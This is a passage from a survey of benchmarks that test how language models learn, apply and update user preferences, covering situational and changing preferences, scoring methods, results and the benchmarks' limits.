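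These tags are much better grounded than random likes and dislikes, but the histories don't belong to individual people. To protect privacy, Meta pooled the records of about ten people with similar interests and drew each synthetic user's history from the pool. Two conflicting likes may therefore come from different people, and an apparent change of mind could be an effect of the sampling. Each history also covers only 30 days, which is too short to show most lasting changes.

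To test for outdated memories, the benchmark gives some preferences an end date. For example, someone planning a trip may want posts about the destination only until they get home. The model ranks recommendations before and after the end date, and should use the preference only while it is active.

Other tests penalise excessive personalisation, where the assistant uses true information about the user in a way that is repetitive, irrelevant or socially inappropriate. In one example, a hotel recommendation shouldn't mention the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery. Adding a memory system increased excessive personalisation in some models and reduced it in others. PrefEval couldn't have detected this, because the right response in its main test is always to apply the preference.

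### RealPref and the odd one out

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, focus on how clearly users express themselves. Their benchmark, RealPref, has 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. Each user has ten original preferences and three more that someone could reasonably infer from them. The conversations express each original preference in four ways:

- a direct statement
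- an explicit mention during a conversation about something else
- a stylistic hint, such as a metaphor or a rhetorical question
- feedback about experiences, spread over several sessions.

Guo and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on histories of up to 247,000 tokens. Scores generally fell as the history grew longer and the preferences became less explicit, most clearly for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers suggest that how a user expressed a preference mattered less for the other models because they rarely used preferences in their own writing.

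A smaller experiment with Qwen3-235B compared two ways of supplying information from a long history. When a search program retrieved the most relevant earlier messages, the model scored 4.45 out of 5 for awareness of directly stated preferences but 3.70 for those revealed through feedback. With a memory system called Mem0, the scores were 4.48 and 4.29. So a good memory system may remove much of the difficulty of handling this kind of implicit preference.

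Guo and colleagues also gave a model the multiple-choice questions without any history. It scored 56.3%, well above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. In one question, the user finds gym routines monotonous, and the options are three structured exercise plans and a community dance event. A model can pick the dance event just because it is the odd one out. When the same model judged a single option as suitable or unsuitable, it scored 54.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

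PrefEval's multiple-choice questions also have one option that follows the preference and three that conflict with it. This may help explain why, after about 100,000 tokens of history, Claude 3 Sonnet still scored 49% on them although only 8% of its written answers followed the preference. The first two versions of PersonaMem reduce this problem by leaving out questions that a model could answer without the history.

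Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a good personalised answer. For preference awareness, RealPref's judge gives the lowest score to an answer that doesn't mention or reflect the preference, and high scores to answers that mention it and build on it. *PersonaMem-v3* fails answers that use personal information too explicitly, for example by telling users "I know you like X". An answer that begins "Given your preference for boutique guesthouses" is a model answer in RealPref's instructions, but might well fail in *PersonaMem-v3*.

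PersonaLens, another 2025 benchmark, tests more than single replies. Guo and colleagues describe it as an interactive environment in which the assistant must personalise its help with a task.

### Recall and likeability

*LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that most personalisation benchmarks test whether a model remembers and applies facts, but not whether the user likes talking to it. The paper extends this criticism to HiCUPID, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with reference answers and reports how often the model wins.

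LikeBench has 50 invented users, whose profiles describe their personality in detail and specify conversational preferences such as directness and length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet plays each user over ten sessions of five turns and scores every reply from 1 to 5 on whichever of seven qualities apply. The qualities include whether the length, formality and humour suit the user, and whether the assistant brings up earlier details naturally. Afterwards, the model under test lists what it remembers about the user.

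Better recall doesn't guarantee more likeable answers. Qwen3-235B recalled 43 facts per user with 93% accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 recalled 17 with 86% accuracy, but DeepSeek R1 scored higher for likeability (3.67 against 2.87). Qwen3 did especially badly on length, scoring 2.31 against DeepSeek R1's 3.65. A model can still do well on both, as GPT-5 did with a strong memory and the highest likeability score (3.94).

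The two models differ in much more than memory, so the comparison can't show how much recall contributes to likeability. The scores also come from the model that played the user, and the researchers themselves reviewed answers for only five profiles. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides stronger evidence that remembering more doesn't always help, because real users often preferred answers written without their memories.

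### Scope, strength, conflict, reason and date

In the notation of the first section, R(x, r; u_t) is how well response r to request x suits a user in state u_t. A simple tag p replaces this with

K(r; p) = 1 if r is consistent with p, and 0 otherwise.

The situation in x, the time t, everything else the user wants and the strength of each preference are all missing.

A stated preference can leave its scope unclear. "I don't like jazz" doesn't specify whether the user would mind jazz in the background at dinner or want to avoid a museum of jazz history. A model can recall a preference perfectly and still apply it in the wrong situation. In *BenchPreS* (2026), all ten models recalled all the tested preferences, so their errors came mainly from misjudging when to apply them. CUPID and PrefDisco, covered in the next section, tie preferences to situations.

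Two conversations in PrefEval can share a preference tag but express preferences of different strength. In one illustration, a user says "I dislike eating seafood due to an allergy". In the choice version, the same user rejects a seafood platter as "too seafood-heavy for my liking". Someone reading only the second conversation would infer a mild distaste and might reasonably suggest a soup made with fish stock, which could be dangerous for someone with an allergy.

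RealPref recovers some of this information by sorting preferences into types. An answer that suggests alternatives loses marks if the user accepts only one kind of thing, but not if the user merely likes that kind.

Designers usually test one tag at a time, but real decisions often involve several preferences, which can conflict. Suppose a user who dislikes jazz but also cares about food is choosing between an excellent restaurant with a jazz band and a mediocre one without music. The excellent restaurant would be worth 9 to the user without the band, and the mediocre one is worth 5. If the band lowers the excellent restaurant's value to 7, the user still prefers it. If the band lowers it to 3, the user prefers the mediocre one. Under the answer key for "I don't like jazz", the restaurant with the band is the wrong answer in both cases.

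Zhao and colleagues had the user state two contradictory preferences and checked whether the model followed the later one. Two Claude models followed the later preference more often when it contradicted the earlier one than when the two were unrelated. This does not test whether a model can weigh one preference against another.

A person might avoid seafood because of an allergy, the taste or concern about overfishing, and the reason determines whether they would eat farmed mussels or prawn-flavoured crisps. RealPref's inferred preferences depend on such reasons. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. Models did worse on the inferred preferences than on the original ones. Some of the expected answers are debatable, though, because a person can care about animal testing and still buy the cheapest cleaning products.

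In a benchmark with fixed profiles, a user's preferences never change. Rahman and colleagues noticed that this counted against GPT-5, which tended to introduce jokes as a conversation went on. Some people who dislike jokes from a stranger might come to like them later, but the simulated users couldn't. PersonaMem attaches dates to preferences, and HorizonBench, by Li and colleagues, links preference changes to life events.

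Designers can restore any of these details by writing longer tags. For example, "Dislikes jazz at concerts, but doesn't mind it over dinner if the food is good" includes where the preference applies and roughly what can outweigh it. But designers would have to invent these details too, and the answer key might be wrong under any condition they leave out.

### Why a known answer helps

Guo and colleagues accept that invented users may not behave like real ones, and describe RealPref as a controlled diagnostic test rather than a full simulation of users. The case for this approach is that researchers can locate the cause of an error only if they know the right answer.

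In PrefEval, Claude 3 Sonnet followed 13% of explicit preferences after ten turns without a reminder and 99% with one. The preferences and questions were the same, so the model still had the information but failed to use it without the reminder. Guo and colleagues propose similar comparisons. If a model picks the right option but ignores the preference when it writes its own answer, it probably doesn't apply the preference without prompting. If the preference is in the prompt and the model still violates it, the problem lies in composing the answer.

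Low scores on PrefEval are worth taking seriously even though the preferences don't belong to real people. A model that overlooks an invented user's plain statement that they dislike jazz will probably overlook a real user's too. High scores are weaker evidence, because a model can do very well by applying every preference it has seen, whatever the situation.

This is more of a concern when models are trained on such tests. Zhao and colleagues trained the small model Mistral-7B on 80% of PrefEval's topics, and it became much better at following preferences in the other 20%. That helps users whose stated wishes assistants had been ignoring. But the training data contained no cases where the model should not have applied a preference, so the model couldn't learn from it when to hold back.

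### What people checked

The designers of these benchmarks did use human reviewers, but mostly to check whether the data were consistent and plausible.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the preferences | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| PrefEval | GPT-4 and Claude models, with the researchers | The quality of the pairs, and 200 of the judge's decisions |
| PersonaMem, version 1 | GPT-4o | 90 questions and answers, all about one user |
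| PersonaMem, version 2 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 did the validation instead |
| RealPref | GPT-4.1 | The plausibility of profiles, 200 questions about implicit preferences, and 100 scored answers |
| LikeBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Answers for five users |

In the first version of PersonaMem, three volunteers from the researchers' institutions judged the official answer correct in 97.8% of cases and better than all the alternatives in 90%. They agreed less with one another about whether it was the best answer, which depends more on taste. For RealPref, people who read the relevant conversation picked the option that matched the user's implicit preference 96–98% of the time. These checks show that a reader can recover the preference tag from the conversation, but not that real people have preferences like these or express them in this way.

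Nobody can ask an invented user whether a tag is accurate. Researchers could ask real people to describe their preferences, write tags from the descriptions, and check whether the tags predict which answers the same people choose a few weeks later. None of the five benchmarks in the table reports a test like this, although Zhao and colleagues recommend using real users' preferences in future work. As a later section covers, other researchers have since had people check attributes drawn from some of these datasets. *PersonaMem-v3* comes closer for social media feeds, because it scores the model's ranking against posts that the user went on to engage with. But Meta pooled the records so that no one could trace them to individuals, which means researchers can't ask those users about their preferences.

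## Tests of preferences that depend on the situation

People can want opposite things in different situations without changing their minds. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who asks the same medical question twice. She wants technical terms when she is studying for an exam, but plain language when she is having an emergency herself. This is a contextual preference, like Ana's wish for short answers at the office.

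To test for this, a benchmark can keep the preference and the request the same and change only the situation, so that the right answer changes. *PairPref* has 1,227 such pairs. In one, a user at a market stall wants advice on which coffee to buy, and the assistant knows that they drink only single-origin coffee brewed by hand. In the first situation the user has enough credit for it, and in the second only enough for coffee from the self-serve urn. A model that ignores the situation and applies the preference with probability p each time, independently, gets both situations right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

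When eight models from 2026 chose among four replies, the best, Claude Opus 5, got both situations right in 66.4% of pairs. When the models wrote their own answers, none got both right in more than 18.3% of pairs, and they applied the preference in both situations in 71–92% of pairs. These figures leave out answers that hedged by covering both possibilities, although some users might have found such answers good.

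*BenchPreS* tests whether models carry a user's chat preferences, such as jokes and emojis, into formal messages to people like loan officers. GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. An instruction to use only suitable preferences cut Gemini's figure to 13%. A stricter instruction helped less in PairPref, where the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra applied the preference in both situations fell from 71% to 54%. This may be because emojis in a loan application are wrong for almost anyone, whereas models in PairPref have to work out what the circumstances imply.

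S2Pref, a dataset of 10,000 entries, divides preferences into stable and situational ones, but a preference can be both. For example, a user might want short answers at the office for months, which is a preference that is stable over time but still depends on the situation.

### CUPID

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can learn situation-dependent preferences from earlier conversations. In its example, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another.

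They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet invent 252 users and give each one eight "context factors". These are people, places, tools or activities in the user's life, each paired with a preference about how to do a task. One such preference is for instructions in small numbered steps, with a check after each major section. A simulated user then holds a series of conversations, which run as follows:

1. The user makes a request that names one context factor, such as the colleague involved.
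2. An assistant model answers.
3. The user scores the answer from 1 to 10 against the preference, and gives feedback that hints at the problem without stating the preference.
4. The assistant tries again, until the score reaches 10.

The test gives a model eight earlier conversations and a new request. The 756 histories fall into three equal groups. In *consistent* cases, at least one earlier conversation has the same context factor and preference as the new request. *Contrastive* cases also include a conversation where a different factor is paired with the opposite preference. *Changing* cases include older conversations where the user held the opposite preference for the same factor.

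Kim and colleagues call the histories human-curated because people checked and edited them, but the users are simulated. Two annotators marked the messages that expressed each preference, and the researchers revised about 9% of the cases.

In the first task, inference, the model describes the preference that applies to the new request. GPT-4o splits the true preference and the model's description into checklists and compares them, giving each item 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. Precision is the average score of the items in the model's description, and recall is the average score of the items in the true preference. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

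Suppose Ana's preference at the office has three parts: a short answer, one clear recommendation and no background. A model predicts four parts: a short answer, one recommendation, a formal tone and a list of prices. Two of the four are correct, so precision is 50%. The model identified two of the three true parts, so recall is 67%, and F1 is 57%. This is close to the best result in the study, 55.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

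The table gives F1 scores for four of the ten models and the average for all ten. The last column gives the scores when models saw only the earlier conversations that shared the current preference.

| Model | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing | Relevant conversations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
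| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 52.5 |
| Average of ten | 42.1 | 39.9 | 47.4 | 66.6 |

Adding a directly opposed preference lowered the models' scores by only about two points on average, while removing the irrelevant conversations raised them by more than 20. So the models' main difficulty was finding the right conversation. Kim and colleagues read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst descriptions and found that 86% of the errors came from using the wrong context.

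Most models did best on the cases where preferences changed, which surprised the researchers. In these cases the current preference tends to appear late in the history, and the models generally did better when the relevant conversations were recent. They may therefore have relied on the latest conversations without detecting the change.

In the second task, generation, the model answers the request and GPT-4o scores from 1 to 10 how well the answer satisfies the preference. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 7.68, and its score rose to 9.66 when it was told the preference. Most of the ten models scored close to or above 9 when told, so they could follow these preferences once they knew them.

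All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better. CUPID is easier than real use in one respect, because every request includes the factor that matters, whereas Ana doesn't mention that she is at the office when she asks a question.

### PrefDisco and the value of asking

In PrefDisco, the model has no history and can learn about the user only by asking. Li and colleagues took problems from ten existing benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and paired them with 100 invented users to make 10,000 scenarios. Each scenario has its own sparse set of preferences. Out of 20–25 possible attributes, such as the amount of jargon or empathy, only those relevant to the problem count. Each of these has a value v_j and a weight w_j, and the weights add up to 1. The score for an answer r is

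PrefAlign(r) = Σ w_j · g_j(r, v_j)

where g_j is an LLM judge's rating, up to 5, of how well the answer suits the user on attribute j. If empathy has a weight of 0.7 and jargon 0.3, an answer rated 4 for empathy and 2 for jargon scores 3.4.

The simulated user answers only what the model asks and volunteers nothing, and the conversation can last at most five turns. Li and colleagues compared the final answer with a generic answer, written without any information about the user, and with one written with full knowledge of the preferences:

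normalised score = 100 × (after asking − generic) / (full knowledge − generic)

They tested 21 models, all now superseded, on the ten sets of problems. In 61 of the 210 combinations (29%) the score was negative, meaning that the answer given after asking questions suited the user less well than a generic one. Sixteen of these scores were within five points of zero and could easily be noise. The largest losses may also be overstated, because the formula exaggerates losses when full knowledge helps little. If a generic answer scores 3.8 and a fully informed one 4.0, a drop to 3.7 counts as −50. Even in the best combination, asking questions achieved only 40% of the improvement that full knowledge would have brought.

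The models asked fewer than two questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better (a correlation of 0.445). But when Li and colleagues fixed the number at two, four or eight, asking more questions improved results on social reasoning and worsened them on mathematics and science.

Personalisation also made the models less accurate overall. With no information about the user, they solved 65.2% of problems, compared with 61.8% when told the preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask about them. Most of the loss came from trying to satisfy the preferences rather than from the conversation. Accuracy fell by 12.1% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but rose by 5.4% on common-sense questions.

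*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) reports more favourable results for asking users about their preferences. Models could generally uncover hidden preferences through conversation in its three tasks, although their success varied greatly between them. Here too, a model plays the user.

### VIBE-Bench

A model can solve many personalisation tests by searching the history for words or topics that resemble the request. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) try to rule this out in *VIBE-Bench*. Their 3,504 invented users talk about their work and hobbies in two to four conversations, and the similarity between this history and the later request is close to zero.

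In the first task, the user describes something distressing. The model has to infer the user's personality from earlier conversations, choose a way of coping that suits that personality, and write a supportive reply. The answer key comes from psychological research on how the "Big Five" personality traits relate to ways of managing emotions. In the second task, the model infers the user's occupation, works out which of six types of interest usually goes with it, and decides whether the user's hobbies are of the same type.

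The table shows accuracy on 128 hand-checked cases, averaged over six models for each method.

| Method | Coping strategy | Job and hobbies match |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| Full history in the prompt | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| Summary of the user in the prompt | 24.2% | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuning on similar cases | 18.0% | 84.0% |

On the first task, the gain from the summary is three or four cases out of 128. Fine-tuning made the wording of the replies much more like the reference answers but didn't improve the choice of strategy. Two fine-tuned models scored 100% when the history stated the user's preferred strategy outright. They scored 57% and 68% when Jiang and colleagues filled in the other steps but left the models to link personality to strategy, so making that link was a large part of the difficulty.

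But the link describes an average across many people. Jiang and colleagues say that users with the same traits may want different things, and that such patterns shouldn't override what a user says. A model could get full marks by treating every anxious person alike, much as models relied on stereotypes in PersonaMem. The second task also doesn't test what the user wants from an answer. VIBE-Bench tests whether a model can apply a general pattern to a new person, which is useful when nothing else is known about them. A high score wouldn't show that the model had understood the individual.

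### Preferences that appear after an answer

In the benchmarks described so far, the user always has a preference before the assistant replies. *DimSteer* (2026) draws on Paul Slovic's argument that people often form preferences on the spot, from the options and trade-offs they encounter. For example, someone writing a message may not know they want it to be warmer until a tool shows them they can adjust its warmth.

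Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, try to capture preferences that depend on the situation in a dataset of more than 10,000 simulated conversations. A simulated user makes a request, reads the answer, and either asks for changes or ends the conversation. Another model adds typos, vague wording and contradictions. Human raters scored the plausibility of this noise at 4.94 out of 5.

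Ma and colleagues say that their users' preferences emerge only once they see an answer. Their formula for the user's feedback f_t shows a more limited process:

f_t = M_user(s, q_t, a_t, h_{t−1})

M_user is the model playing the user, q_t is the request, a_t is the answer and h_{t−1} is the earlier conversation. The preferences are in s, a set of instructions that another model writes from the user's profile before the conversation starts. The answer affects what the user says but doesn't change s, so the preference it reveals was already there.

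*DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives the simulated user limited self-knowledge. A user who wants a story about a cat may at first only be able to suggest "a smaller, more domestic animal". They can ask for a cat after becoming aware of that wish, though the wish is still scripted. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a language model writes the simulated shopper's replies, but ordinary code determines what the shopper may reveal and whether they accept a product.

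Researchers could test whether answers form preferences by showing two randomly chosen groups of people different first answers, then asking both groups to choose between the same two replies. If the groups choose differently, the first answer influenced what they wanted. Researchers can't measure the size of this effect in people by using a simulated user with fixed instructions.

### Can designers list the situations?

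Unlike fixed tags, these designs can show when a model applies a preference where it doesn't belong or never asks what the user wants. The designers still write the rule that connects the situation to the preference.

| Benchmark | What the right answer depends on | How the model can learn the preference | What the designers fix in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairPref | A circumstance, such as money or company | A list of memories | The preference and when it applies |
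| CUPID | A person, place or other factor named in the request | Feedback in earlier conversations | One current preference for each factor |
| PrefDisco | The problem and the user | Questions | The relevant attributes, their values and weights |
| VIBE-Bench, first task | The user's personality and a distressing event | Clues in unrelated conversations | Which strategies suit which personality |
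| Ma and colleagues' dataset | The user's profile | Reactions to answers | The instructions for the simulated user |

Most of these tests also assume that a label can describe the situation. *SimGuide* (2026) gives each of nine invented users two to five separate contexts, and the correct plan depends on which one is active. CUPID assumes that a single factor determines what the user wants in each conversation.

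Situations can vary by degree. Suppose Ana prefers a long answer whenever she has more than ten minutes to read it, and a short one otherwise. She usually has about five minutes at the office, so the label "office" predicts her preference correctly on most days, but not on a quiet afternoon when she has half an hour to spare. A designer could add a label for quiet afternoons, but another user's cut-off might be three minutes. Circumstances also combine, so ten that are each either present or absent make 2^10 = 1,024 situations, far more than anyone could ask a user about. These problems matter more if people vary as much as Harry, Ngong and colleagues suggest in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, which attributes 74% of the variation in Reddit users' psychological profiles to differences within the same person.

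Labels for when a preference applies can be reliable if the cases are clear. Two annotators who judged 200 of PairPref's pairs agreed 99.25% of the time, although they saw a revised sample rather than the version used to test the models. BenchPreS leaves out cases where judgements might differ between cultures. In PrefDisco, where three people judged which attributes mattered for a problem, agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.463, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The figures aren't directly comparable because they measure agreement on different kinds of judgement, but some of the high agreement probably comes from choosing easy cases.

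Even a clear case can have more than one reasonable answer. When the user in PairPref's coffee example could afford only the urn, Claude Opus 5 advised skipping it and visiting another shop later. The LLM judge marked this as a failure to fit the situation, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might have been happy to wait.

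## Tests of preferences that change over time

The tests in the previous section keep the user the same and vary the situation. Tests of preference change do the reverse. How hard a change is to notice depends on what the user says about it. The assistant could learn in three ways that Ana now wants long answers at work:

- She states the change, for example by saying that she used to want short answers at work but now wants long ones.
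- She says something that conflicts with an earlier remark, without mentioning that remark. If she asked for "just the recommendation" in March, she might ask for the full argument in July.
- She mentions only her new job, and the assistant has to work out what that implies.

When a user states that a preference has changed, as in PersonaMem, a model can find the latest statement and use it. If the user makes conflicting remarks without mentioning a change, the model also has to recognise that the later remark replaces the earlier one. If the model is told only about an event in the user's life, it has to predict how the user will react, and it may be wrong.

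### Changes the user states

*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ICF-Bench, a set of about 2,000 conversations in which a model should disregard some of what it has read. In the part on changing preferences, the user explicitly reverses an earlier preference. Models did well when a conversation contained nothing to disregard and much worse when it did. Models with better memories weren't correspondingly better at disregarding outdated information.

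In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on the preference part. Its accuracy was almost the same whether it wrote an answer or picked from options, but it fell back on the old preference in 82.1% of its written errors and only 29.4% of its multiple-choice errors. A multiple-choice test can therefore hide a model's tendency to rely on an old preference.

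The same researchers wrote 1,200 conversations in which a user revises preferences about meals, music or ways of learning. If the user mentioned the old preference again shortly before the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old preference as the current one in at least 75% of cases. Such a mention might suggest that the user had gone back to the old preference, so the researchers also tested a version in which the user says it no longer applies. Moving that sentence closer to the question still raised Qwen2.5-7B's error rate from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o made no errors of this kind in either position.

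Qwen2.5-7B still encoded the updated preference when it made these errors. A simple classifier trained to read the model's internal state gave the current preference an average probability of about 85%, compared with 3–6% when the researchers shuffled the labels. They corrected most of the errors without retraining the model by shifting its attention towards the current preference.

Newer models handle simple updates much better. After 256 revisions of a single item, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Long chains of dependent updates are still difficult, though few users revise their tastes in such a complicated way. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered only 9 of 40 questions about logs with 2,048 operations, such as moving parcels between warehouse slots.

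### Memora and the cost of outdated information

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark in which ten invented professionals tell an assistant about their preferences, activities and goals over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,991 sessions per person. Each contains about 1,170 additions, updates and deletions, and more than a third of these are updates or deletions. The model has to recall facts, reason about them and make recommendations. For example, a user who has grown bored with Christopher Nolan's films should get a different suggestion, such as *The Grand Budapest Hotel*.

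The score takes away marks for using outdated information:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

P is the share of required current information that the answer includes. F is the share of outdated information that the answer leaves out. The weight λ is the share of all checks that are for outdated information. Three LLM judges vote on each check, and their decisions agreed with people's 88.3% of the time.

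Suppose a request for film suggestions has five checks on the user's current tastes and one on their former liking for Nolan. An answer that meets all five but also suggests a Nolan film has P = 1, F = 0 and λ = 1/6, so it scores 0.83. It would get full marks on a test that covered only current information. Even with the penalty, the score is high for an answer that might annoy the user.

Four language models scored 44–53 out of 100 on recommendations from quarterly histories, and six memory systems scored 34–46. The memory systems all used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, a much weaker model than GPT-5.2 or the others tested directly, so the comparison doesn't show that memory systems make recommendations worse. Uddin and colleagues read 25 faulty recommendations from the best memory system and traced 16 to outdated memories.

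Longer histories increased the total penalty for memory systems but reduced it for language models. The language models' penalty fell because the longest histories didn't fit in their prompts, so much of the outdated information was missing, along with current information they needed. The models hadn't become better at discarding old preferences.

### Conflicts and consequences in STALE

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how assistants handle changes that the user never points out. In some of its 400 scenarios, a later remark conflicts with an earlier one about the same thing. For example, a user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the others, a change in one part of the user's life affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, so the assistant should stop planning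 bicycle commutes.

Language models wrote the scenarios and experts reviewed them. The researchers then placed the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario has three questions. In the cycling example, they would be:

- a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work
- a request that assumes the old state, such as one for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day
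- an ordinary request for help planning this week's commute.

The table gives the percentage of answers that passed. LightMem is an existing memory system, and CUPMem is the researchers' own. Both use GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% overall without a memory system.

| Scenario and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | LightMem | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same thing: direct | 92.0 | 76.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
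| Same thing: old assumption | 30.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Same thing: ordinary | 71.0 | 39.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Knock-on effect: direct | 69.0 | 42.0 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
| Knock-on effect: old assumption | 14.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Knock-on effect: ordinary | 55.0 | 23.0 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the existing systems, at 55.2%. It would average about 72% without the questions that contain an old assumption. Failing those questions isn't always a mistake in practice. A real user who says they ride every day is giving the assistant new evidence that their leg may have healed since they last mentioned it.

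Qwen3.5-27B usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but was much less likely to use the new one when answering an ordinary request. LightMem had a similar problem. On the direct questions, its search found the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but 56.1% of the answers given with that evidence were wrong. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often retrieved the old memory that the evidence contradicted, but marked only 3.3% of those memories for updating.

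CUPMem checks for such conflicts as soon as it stores new information. It also looks for knock-on effects, such as an old commute becoming impossible after a house move. CUPMem greatly improved GPT-4o-mini's overall score but still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests, which are closest to what users ask.

Many of these changes affect what a user can do rather than what they like. The cyclist with the broken leg probably still enjoys cycling and may take it up again in a few months. Some of the inferences are also debatable. In one example, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot. The expected answer is that they no longer live there, but they could be on holiday in the desert.

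### Preferences that build up in PERMA

Sometimes the assistant needs to add new details about a user's preferences without discarding old ones. For example, a user might ask for wine tastings and later explain that they like them with cheese. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this kind of change. It has ten invented users and 2,166 preference details, which emerge over about 800 events. Each event either introduces a preference or refines an existing one, often through the user's reactions to the assistant's suggestions.

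The researchers made some conversations messier by adding vague requests, changes of topic and inconsistent wishes. For example, a user asks for the week's biggest conference and then decides that such events are too crowded. They also rewrote some messages to match the style of real users in WildChat.

PERMA uses eight-option multiple-choice questions and a test in which a simulated user supplies missing details until the model's answer fits. The second test can measure how much a user has to repeat. Both can be run at several points in the history to show whether a model loses track as details accumulate. Memory systems that linked related conversations did better than a search through the raw text, but they still had trouble combining preferences from different parts of the user's life.

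A model could do well at this kind of accumulation and still be poor at dropping old preferences when new ones replace them. Li and colleagues designed HorizonBench to test this second ability.

### How HorizonBench creates a change

HorizonBench simulates six months of a user's life. The November 2026 version uses three generator models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash), each of which produced 120 users:

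1. The generator keeps a graph of the user's preferences, how they depend on one another and what caused each change.
2. It writes a life event that could change several preferences at once. For each one, it chooses a new value and gives a reason.
3. It writes the conversations. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference, although later conversations may reveal it.
4. It writes five replies to one message in a later conversation. Each reply reflects a different value of the same preference, and if the preference has changed, one of them reflects the old value.
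5. Five other models try to answer without the earlier history. The question stays in the benchmark only if all five get it wrong.

Li and colleagues set how often preferences change, and by how much, using 13 weeks of repeated ratings from real people, which the next section covers.

In one example, the user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a break-up in September, she responds well to comforting stories. Over the following weeks, her restaurant has a fire and she wins a heritage award, and by November the generator has changed her preference to step-by-step plans. In December, she asks for a "confidence jolt" because she is nervous about a radio debate the next day. The correct reply lists three steps. The reply that reflects her old preference is a story about walking to City Hall, and the other three offer questions, quick tips or sympathy.

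This example shows how hard it can be to tell a changed preference from a contextual one. The same person could want stories after a break-up and a plan before a debate at any time of year. All five models in the last step chose something else, so the situation alone evidently didn't make the answer obvious.

Each user has about 160 conversations on average, and a full history is roughly 163,000 tokens long. In the standard test, at least 30 days have passed since the user last expressed the preference. Of the 4,245 questions, 2,484 are about preferences that changed and 1,761 are about preferences that didn't.

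### What the models scored

Li and colleagues tested 25 models, the newest from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8%. The average was 26.3%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, and ten models did worse than guessing.

The models averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, a gap of 2.7 points when calculated from the unrounded scores. All 25 models did worse on the changed preferences, but they answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent. A more suitable calculation allows for differences between the simulated users and puts the gap between 1.1 and 4.2 points.

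When a preference has changed, four of the five options are wrong, and one of those four is the old preference. If models spread their errors evenly, they would choose the old preference in 25% of errors. On average, they chose it in 29.2% (95% confidence interval 26.9% to 31.4%). Li and colleagues conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what the user now prefers are separate capabilities, and that current systems lack the second.

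### The effect of one added sentence

The most direct evidence for this conclusion comes from an experiment on two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. This cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300, so the models no longer had to search a long history.

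They then had the user state the new preference in one sentence added to the conversation about the event. The table shows the percentage of all answers that were correct and the percentage that matched the old preference.

| Input | GPT-6 Astra, correct | GPT-6 Astra, old | Gemini 4 Argon, correct | Gemini 4 Argon, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 29.5 | 63.5 | 19.5 |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 23.5 |
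| Relevant conversations, change stated | 49.0 | 24.5 | 69.0 | 17.0 |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6 Astra gained most on the 109 questions where the event was the only evidence of the change, with accuracy rising from 20.2% to 46.8%.

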